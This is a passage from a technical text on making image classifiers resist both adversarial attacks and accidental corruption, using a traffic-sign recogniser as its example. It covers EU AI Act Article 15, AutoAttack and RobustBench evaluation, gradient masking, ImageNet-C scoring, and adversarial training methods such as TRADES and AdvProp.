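| Training | Clean accuracy | Random changes up to 0.03 | Random changes up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
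|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.00 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.00 |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |

The random-change scores are percentages of the images that the network classified correctly to begin with, while the AutoAttack score is a percentage of all test images. Zhang and colleagues argue that staying wrong under noise is not robustness, which is reasonable, but their choice makes networks with low clean accuracy look better. If images misread at the start count as failures, the ordinary network gets about 93% right under the smaller random changes and the PGD-trained network only 84%. Under the larger changes, the ordinary network gets about 45% right and the PGD-trained network about 80%. The sign recogniser's owner cares about all signs, so it is better to count the initial errors as failures for that purpose.

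The score also depends on the noise distribution. With the limit at 0.12, the ordinary network scored 47.07% under uniform noise but 30.6% under Gaussian noise. Real distributions are often unknown, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately cautious estimate for that case. It also distinguishes disturbances whose distribution is the same for every input, such as constant camera vibration, from those that depend on the input.

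Testing for rare failures takes many draws. If a network makes no error in n independent draws, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Confirming the 99.9% target for sensor noise therefore takes around 3,000 error-free draws for each sign, and confirming a limit of one failure in a million would take around three million.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

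European law also treats accidents and attacks separately. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Paragraph 4, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy such as backup plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples.

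Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match Article 15(4) of the Act to research on noise and distribution shift, and Article 15(5) to research on adversarial examples. They read the duty on accidental failures as slightly stricter, because "as resilient as possible" is stronger than "resilient". The Act may be stricter here because providers have more control over errors and faults than over what attackers do. The difference may matter little in practice, since the Act also accepts some remaining risk and asks providers to balance its requirements against one another.

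Article 15 sets no norm bound, corruption list or minimum score. It leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the duties apply to a whole system, whereas researchers usually test a model alone. For the sign recogniser, the system would include the camera, the program that crops signs from the images and any map that provides a backup speed limit.

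As of December 2026, the duties in Article 15 do not yet apply, because an amending law of 8 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain systems in education, employment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

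Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to a recogniser built into a car, because EU vehicle-safety law is listed in Section B of Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed vehicle rules for AI systems that are safety components. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it does not set an accuracy level for manufacturers. The same network would fall under Annex III if a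 road operator used it as a safety component in managing traffic.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the absence of an official test, researchers usually start with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), because the outcome of PGD depends heavily on its settings. A badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a weak network look strong. AutoAttack combines four attacks whose standard version needs no tuning:

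- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduces its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point it has found.
- A targeted version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and tries several wrong labels in turn.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another label.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores and no gradients.

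An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. Each attack can therefore catch vulnerable images that the others miss.

Auto-PGD needs the second loss because cross-entropy can stop giving useful gradients. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the only other score by 1. The correct label then has a probability of about 0.73, and the gradient is large enough to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all answers unchanged, but raises that probability so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient all but vanishes, although the network is no harder to fool. The alternative loss, in its untargeted form, is a ratio of score differences:

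−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the correct label's score. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

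RobustBench applies AutoAttack to networks submitted by researchers, using the same norm bounds for all of them. The ranking excludes networks that generally have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because AutoAttack may overestimate their accuracy. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the ranking can use the lower result. RobustBench also has separate tables for common corruptions, and some networks appear in both the attack and corruption tables. Muthukumar and colleagues observed in early 2025 that progress on the attack rankings had levelled off in recent years.

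A high RobustBench score would be only partial evidence that the sign recogniser meets its targets. It would cover small digital changes but not stickers, and it would be based on different images and labels. The engineers would have to run AutoAttack on their own network with road signs, and write a separate attack for stickers that averages over viewing angles and lighting.

### Gradient masking and how to recognise it

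Most of the attacks in AutoAttack follow gradients, which a defence can hide without making the network any safer. Suppose the sign recogniser rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A pixel at level 118 becomes 112, and moving it to 119 still gives 112. The measured gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker can still move the pixel from 118 to 121, which rounds to 128, so a change of three levels becomes a change of 16 in the network's input.

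Athalye, Carlini and Wagner exposed this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, using a different technique for each cause:

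- Some defences included a step with no useful gradient, like the rounding above. The attackers ran the real step when computing the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can simply be the unrounded pixel.
- Other defences altered each input at random, so that a single gradient was unreliable. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.
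- Defences that repeatedly adjusted the input before classifying it made gradients vanish or grow out of control. The attackers rewrote the problem so that they could search without following the gradient through every adjustment.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of about 8/255.

Several patterns in test results should make an evaluator suspect masking:

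- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- A black-box or transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has more information.
- Random search finds errors within the bound where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the norm bound does not lower accuracy, or an attack with no bound at all still fails on some images. An unlimited attacker can replace a stop sign with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.
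- Accuracy in random noise is no better than that of an undefended network, the warning sign that Ford and colleagues recommended.

None of these proves that a defence does not work, and the attack-trained MNIST network is an exception to the last one. Passing every check does not prove that a defence works either, because the evaluator may have used the wrong attack.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is based on the defence's design. If the sign recogniser has a second network that rejects suspicious images, that network will catch some images made to fool only the classifier. The attacker should search for an image that both produces the wrong label and passes the check. If the system rounds, crops or adds noise, the attack has to include that step.

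Researchers can overestimate a defence's strength even when they test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences whose creators had tried such attacks. One defence used a component that made the network's scores jump abruptly as the input changed. This made the gradient at a single point useless, but using many nearby points to estimate the direction of attack reduced accuracy almost to zero. The successful attacks were often simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, because each concentrated on the part that made the defence work.

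AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable but prevent it from adapting to an unusual defence. Its score is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and may be far above it for such a defence. An evaluator should run AutoAttack first, then put real effort into an attack designed for the system, ideally written by someone who did not build the defence.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

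Tests for accidental corruption involve no attacker, so the main problem is choosing corruptions that represent real use. ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, applies their 15 corruptions at five severities to 50,000 photographs, which gives 3.75 million test images. It also provides four corruptions for adjusting a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation. Researchers are supposed to keep the main 15 for the final test.

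The benchmark's usual score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption c, it adds the network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network from 2012:

CE(c) = (sum of the network's errors over severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's errors over severities 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to stop the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

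Suppose a network has error rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% at the five severities of Gaussian noise, for an average of 60%. AlexNet's average is 88.6%, so the network's corruption error is 60/88.6, or 67.7%. The next table repeats this calculation for three corruptions and two imaginary networks.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | Network A: error | Network A: ratio | Network B: error | Network B: ratio |
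|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 30.0 | 53.1 | 36.0 | 63.7 |
| Average | 75.7 | 46.7 | 60.6 | 46.7 | 61.9 |

Both networks make the same number of errors overall, but B has the worse score. Its error rate is six points lower on noise but six points higher on brightness, and the brightness difference counts for more because AlexNet makes fewer errors there. For a car, the right weights would depend on how often each condition occurs and how dangerous a misread sign would be. An operator in a foggy region might want to give fog far more weight than either average does.

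A network can also improve its mean corruption error by becoming better at clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% but a relative score of 105%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate by slightly more. The total error matters more for deciding whether a car is safe, while the relative score is better for judging whether a defence has reduced the damage from corruption.

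CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, and papers usually report plain average accuracy or error on it. Other benchmarks add different conditions. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) used the estimated distance to each part of a scene, so that fog thickens farther away and focus blur depends on depth, which is more realistic for a sign at the end of a long road. For traffic signs, the running example, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built *CURE-TSR* from more than two million real and simulated images, with conditions that include rain, snow, haze, dirty lenses and faulty compression.

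Small technical differences can change the scores. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network did far worse on noisy images stored as JPEG files than on images with the same kind of noise added in memory, so testers have to report which version they used.

### When training resembles the test

A corruption score is meant to estimate how well a network will perform under conditions absent from its training. It fails to do this if the training data contains corruptions similar to those in the test. Suppose training with Gaussian noise raises accuracy by 25 points on each of the three noise types in ImageNet-C and changes nothing else. The average over all 15 types rises by five points, so the network looks more robust in general, although it has improved only on noise.

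An augmentation can have a similar effect to a test corruption even if it has a different name, so leaving the exact test corruptions out of training does not solve the problem. *On Interaction Between Data Augmentations and Corruptions* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) measures this similarity by passing clean and altered images through a network and recording how each alteration shifts its internal features on average. This gives every augmentation and corruption a position in the same space. The paper then measures the distance from a corruption's average position to the nearest example that an augmentation could produce. The nearest example matters more than the average one because a broad augmentation may imitate the corruption only occasionally and still teach the network to handle it.

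Networks generally made fewer errors on a corruption when their training augmentation was more similar to it. Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about as hard for an ordinary network. It includes smooth cloud-like noise, sparkles, missing squares in a checkerboard pattern and the distortion of light through water. Several recent augmentations that had performed well on ImageNet-C gave noticeably smaller gains on the new set.

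If the sign recogniser will have to handle sensor noise, training on similar noise is sensible, and the resulting improvement is real. But it is not evidence about how the recogniser will perform with dirt, glare or other conditions that nobody simulated. The engineers should therefore hold back whole families of corruption from training, test on photographs taken in real bad weather, and report results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately.

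### A minimum reporting list

For a network that has to withstand both attacks and corruptions, a useful report includes at least the following:

- **One network:** clean, robust and corruption accuracy for the same parameters and the same settings. Otherwise a developer could report attacks on one version and fog on another.
- **The test set:** its source and size, with a margin of error. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin is about three percentage points either way.
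- **The attacker:** the norm, the bound, the pixel scale, and what the attacker knows and can change.
- **Attack results:** accuracy under AutoAttack and under an adaptive attack on the whole system, including the number of steps, restarts and queries.
- **Checks for masking:** accuracy under one-step, many-step and black-box attacks, in random noise, and as the bound grows until accuracy reaches zero.
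- **Random changes:** the distribution, its size, the number of draws per image and the tolerated failure rate, with initially misread images counted as failures or reported separately.
- **Corruption results:** accuracy for every corruption and severity as well as the average, and the baseline network behind any mean corruption error.
- **Training overlap:** every augmentation used in training, and results on corruptions that do not resemble them.

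## Training on attacks and what it does for corrupted inputs

Adversarial training is the best-tested way to make a network resist attacks. Its effect on accuracy under noise, blur, fog and other corruptions depends mainly on the norm bound used in training. A small bound improves accuracy under most corruptions. Training with the larger bounds that stop serious attacks loses much of this improvement, and accuracy under fog and low contrast falls at any bound.

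### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over the network's parameters of a maximum over the attacker's changes:

min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over training examples. The inner maximum is the attack on one image, and the outer minimum is the training. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training.

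For a simple classifier, the inner maximum has an exact answer. Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1, and the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with positive weights wᵢ. On average, input i equals +μᵢ when the label is +1 and −μᵢ when it is −1. The margin, which is the score multiplied by the label, then averages Σ wᵢμᵢ. An attacker with an L-infinity bound of ε can move every input by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the average margin to

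Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − ε)

An input whose signal μᵢ is smaller than ε now counts against the correct label, so training pushes its weight towards zero. At a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031, a fine texture with a signal of 0.02 becomes harmful, while a broad shape with a signal of 0.10 keeps 0.069. At 1/255, or about 0.004, the texture keeps most of its signal. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example suggests that a larger bound lowers clean accuracy by making the network discard details that are informative but easy to overwrite. Tsipras and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018.

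### The training loop and its cost

For a real network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD approximates it. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the norm bound.
3. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on the images, commonly for ten steps.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images using the original correct labels, and update the parameters to lower it.
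5. Discard the attacked images and start again with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

The fifth step distinguishes adversarial training from training on a fixed set of adversarial examples. A network can learn to handle old examples and still be vulnerable to new ones, so adversarial training has to keep generating examples against the network as it changes.

Most of the computation goes into the third step. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training round with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary round. It would be eleven times if the attack steps also needed gradients for the parameters, but they need them only for the pixels. A one-step attack roughly doubles the computation.

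### TRADES and its weight

The min-max objective trains only on attacked images and has no separate setting for clean accuracy. TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds one:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) and p(x′) are the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels before and after the attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term penalises any change in these probabilities without using the correct label, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

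Suppose two networks each choose between two labels for an image. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.8 and 0.7. A has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23, and B has 0.22 and 0.03. The total loss is the clean loss plus β times the divergence. With β at 0.5, A has the lower total, 0.22 compared with 0.24. With β at 5, a value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, B's total is much lower, 0.35 compared with 1.24. In Zhang's CIFAR-10 tests, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

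### The best robust accuracy so far

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's July 2026 comparison of 186 RobustBench networks. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with about 365 million parameters, and its clean accuracy is 93.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024 and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then added 1.6 points without further training.

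MeanSparse changes the network's internal values. Amini and colleagues measured the mean and standard deviation of each channel (the values computed by one filter) over the training images. The step they added replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself and leaves the others alone. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information, but an attacker can exploit them.

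The step is flat near the mean, so no gradient passes through it there, as with pixel rounding. The last 1.6 points are therefore less certain than the first 73.71. AutoAttack's Square Attack needs no gradients, so it offers some protection against a false result, but the gain should also survive an attack that ignores the flat step when it computes gradients.

Smaller networks have come close to the record. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a vision transformer to 72.03% robust accuracy, with higher clean accuracy than the record holder. They used generated training images and also trained the classifier to make its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Encouraging this resemblance raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by up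 to 2.1 points on ImageNet, and clean accuracy rose too.

| Data and L-infinity bound | Network | Parameters (millions, approximate) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 365 | 93.6 | 75.28 | Amini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 365 | 93.68 | 73.71 | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 86 | 95.13 | 72.03 | Huang and colleagues |
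| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 76.30 | 56.42 | Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 76.86 | 55.53 | Huang and colleagues |

Much larger training runs have achieved higher accuracy on ImageNet. The highest published accuracy under AutoAttack appears to be 71.54%, from *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper on the effects of larger networks and more generated images. A billion-parameter network trained on about a billion images had earlier reached 71.0%.

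A network's size alone does not determine how well it withstands attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared published ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 pictures. One with 22.8 million parameters scored 49.5% under AutoAttack, and another with 103.8 million scored 49.6%. Differences of two or three points mean little on a sample of 1,000 pictures.

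### How far more computation could take it

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The team estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. This estimate assumes the training methods and network type of 2024, so better methods could change it.

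They then asked why the curves stop short of 100%. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three of the researchers tried to label those images. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or produced a recognisable picture of something else. Leaving these out raised the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

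The panel was only three colleagues, but the finding affects how to read the rankings. When only large, meaningful changes can fool a network, an attack on a 32-by-32-pixel image sometimes changes the image's true label, even though the 8/255 bound is supposed to be too small to allow this.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what the same network would achieve after ordinary training. Bunzel supplied that figure for nearly all of the 186 networks. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 3.5 under the L2 bound of 0.5, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. With a drop of 7.6 points, the road-sign recogniser would misread about one more sign in every 13 on clear days with no attacker present.

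The CIFAR-10 figures are approximate because more than half of those comparisons use a related design instead of the exact one. The ImageNet comparisons all use the exact design. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a more tightly controlled comparison because it trained the same three transformers both ways. It put the loss at about 10%.

With a very small bound, some networks can avoid the loss of clean accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) reports that adversarial training at 0.5/255 on ImageNet raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. This fits the weighted-sum example, in which a tiny bound removes only the faintest signals. But 0.5/255 is an eighth of the usual ImageNet bound, and such training would do little against a standard attack.

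### How the training bound affects corruption accuracy

Several early studies concluded that adversarial training does not help with corruption. Most used existing networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, so the bounds on the training perturbations were large. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied the bound instead.

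They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, at a range of L-infinity and L2 bounds, and tested each version on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at all five severities. Training otherwise altered the images only with random flips and crops, so the network never trained on anything like the test corruptions. At small bounds they used one-step attacks, which take little compute and work about as well as longer attacks at those bounds.

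An ordinary network classified 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training at 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training at 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no defence. Ford and colleagues had found a gain of almost five points from a network trained at 8/255, so the point at which the benefit disappears depends on the network and the training settings. Both studies found the same losses under fog and low contrast.

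The results for L2 bounds show which types of corruption the network handles better after training on attacks, and how strong those attacks need to be. All figures are percentages of corrupted CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, averaged over corruption severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
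| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
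| Average over all 15 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

At a bound of 0.1, which gave the best average accuracy, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training on 12 of the 15 corruptions and lower on brightness, fog and contrast. At 0.5, the standard L2 bound for attacks, it was higher on only eight. At 1, it was higher on six: the three kinds of noise, frosted-glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. The best bound for impulse noise was ten times the best one for frost. Lowering the bound reduced the losses on fog and contrast but did not remove them, even at 0.01, the smallest bound in the study.

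The gains are surprising because the corruptions are so much larger than the changes used in training. An L2 change of 0.1, the training bound, moves each value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than half a brightness level when spread evenly. Severe Gaussian noise has an L2 length of about 5.3, more than 50 times that bound. Resistance to attacks, by contrast, fades soon after the attacker exceeds the training bound, as Mądry and colleagues had found. The geometry of random noise explains part of the difference, because moving the nearest error slightly farther away moves errors in a typical random direction much farther.

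However, length does not predict which corruptions training on attacks will help with. Severe brightness changes have a length of about 13, compared with about 10 for severe fog, but they do far less harm. Yin and colleagues' frequency account is a better explanation, since noise and compression destroy fine detail while fog washes out broad patterns.

The gains were much smaller on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues repeated the study on 100 ImageNet classes, where the best L-infinity network scored 47.7% on corrupted images and the best L2 network 48.4%, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training. These differences are too small to justify adversarial training as a defence against corruption alone. Even on CIFAR-10, adversarial training was less effective against corruption than AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture and uses no attacks. A network trained with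 AugMix scored 86.6%.

One weakness of the study is that it chose the best bounds using the test corruptions themselves. When the selection was repeated with the four corruptions that the benchmark sets aside for tuning, the choice changed in only one case, and the final accuracy there stayed the same.

Adversarial training at 1/255 also brought the network's confidence closer to its actual accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, cutting the average gap from 16.6 to 10.8 percentage points. This could help a system that falls back on a map when its recogniser's confidence is low.

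### Attacking the network's internal features

L2 and L-infinity bounds are poor measures of how different two pictures look. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many values and hardly anything a person would notice. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a perceptual distance known as LPIPS, which compares the internal values that two images produce in a network:

d(x, x′)² = Σ over layers l of αₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖²

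Here φₗ(x) stands for the internal values at layer l, and αₗ is a weight for that layer. Searching for the most harmful image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because keeping the image within that distance requires a difficult calculation involving the whole network.

Their relaxed version avoids this search. It directly changes the internal values at several layers, limits the L2 length of each layer's change separately, and does not require that a real image could produce all the changes together. One gradient calculation gives the direction for every layer. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 hours for ordinary one-step adversarial training, 0.8 hours without attacks and 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method.

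Average corruption accuracy rose from 83.4% with the best L2 training to 84.1%. Most of the improvement came on corruptions where adversarial training already helped, including impulse noise (75.1% to 79.6%) and frosted-glass blur (77.2% to 80.4%). Accuracy on fog and contrast each fell by almost another point. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the average rose by only 0.4 points. The method was more useful when added to augmentation, raising AugMix's score on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 88.5%.

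### Separate normalisation for attacked images

AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses attacks mainly to improve recognition. It changes batch normalisation, a common step inside networks that subtracts the average of each internal value over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. Attacked images produce different averages from clean ones, so a single set of statistics for both suits neither very well.

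AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together but uses separate normalisation layers for each kind. Both kinds share nearly all the other parameters, so what the network learns from attacks still affects how it handles clean images. The normalisation layers for attacked images are discarded after training. On ImageNet, the method raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points and lowered its mean corruption error by 6.5 points.

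In tests on CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found that AdvProp and plain adversarial training performed about the same on average, but their errors were distributed differently.

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 47.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| L2 adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
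| AdvProp | 94.7 | 77.0 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 82.9 |

AdvProp kept almost all of the ordinary network's accuracy in fog and gained 30 points in Gaussian noise. This makes it the better choice for a car in a foggy region, even though its average accuracy is slightly lower. It needs up to 50% more training time than plain adversarial training with the same number of attacked images. It is also a doubtful defence against attackers, because the normalisation layers used for attacked images in training are removed before the network is put into use.

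### Reliance on the background

Accidental changes also include objects appearing against unfamiliar backgrounds. A recogniser may learn to associate 120 km/h signs with wide motorways, then misread one at a roadworks diversion. Adversarial training can strengthen this kind of shortcut. In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five sets of images and found that these networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did.

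Their analysis of a simple linear model gives a reason. Training against L1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes, or against L2 attacks made the model rely more on the misleading feature. L-infinity training did so only when that feature had a larger scale than the genuine one. The same thing happens in the weighted-sum example, where subtracting ε from every signal damages weak signals most, so it removes a faint but reliable detail and leaves a strong background cue.

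Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions to this trade-off. They considered a problem like Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear over water and land birds over land. In their model, m₁ measures how easily a classifier can separate the birds, m₂ measures the same for the backgrounds, and τ is the weight the classifier gives to the background relative to the bird. Its accuracy is

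Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

with a plus sign when bird and background agree and a minus sign when they conflict. Suppose m₁ is 1, m₂ is 4 and τ is 0.5. The classifier is right on 98% of the matching pictures and 24% of the conflicting ones. If 95% of the training pictures match, it scores 95% in training but only 61% on a test with equal numbers of each. A classifier that ignored the background would score 84% on both, and so would look worse in training.

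Wang and colleagues trained one classifier on clean data, attacked it, and trained a second on the attacked data. When the link between bird type and background was moderately strong, L-infinity attacks made the second classifier rely less on the background across a wide range of conditions. When the link was very strong, this happened only if the birds were easy enough to tell apart. Full adversarial training on the same artificial data gave similar results.

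The evidence comes from linear classifiers and simulated features, so it does not overturn Moayeri and colleagues' finding on real networks. But it does show that adversarial training does not always make a model rely more on backgrounds. The engineers can check their own recogniser by testing it on signs pasted onto unfamiliar backgrounds, before and after adversarial training.

### Attacks on images that are already unusual

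Attacks and accidental noise can also occur together, as when an attacker alters a sign on a foggy day. Robust accuracy measured on clear test images does not cover that case. *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues first released in 2023, tests networks on attacked images from shifted distributions, including common corruptions and newly collected photographs. Across 706 robust networks, robust accuracy fell severely under such shifts.

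The networks' ranking changed much less than their scores. Robust accuracy on shifted images rose roughly linearly with robust accuracy on familiar ones, so a network that does well on the standard test is still a sensible choice. Li and colleagues used the same relationship to predict that existing methods were unlikely to reach high robust accuracy under shift. The recogniser therefore also needs to be tested with AutoAttack on signs that are already foggy, blurred or noisy, because the separate targets for attacks and weather don't cover that combination.

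### Choosing the norm, the bound and the number of steps

The norm used in training should match the attacks the network is required to withstand. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, trained against L-infinity attacks, scored 73.7% under L2 attacks with a bound of 0.5. Amini and colleagues started from a network already ranked first for L2 attacks and reported a record L2 score of 87.3%. For corruption alone, L2 training did slightly better than L-infinity training in Kireev and colleagues' results.

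The bound is the hardest setting to choose, because the best value for corruption on CIFAR-10 was about an eighth of the standard value for attacks. The sign recogniser has to withstand changes of 4/255, so training at 1/255 is unlikely to be enough. The engineers could reasonably train versions at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and slightly above 4/255, measure each one's robust accuracy and its accuracy on every corruption, and keep the smallest bound that meets the attack target. With TRADES, they can also try lowering β before rejecting a bound.

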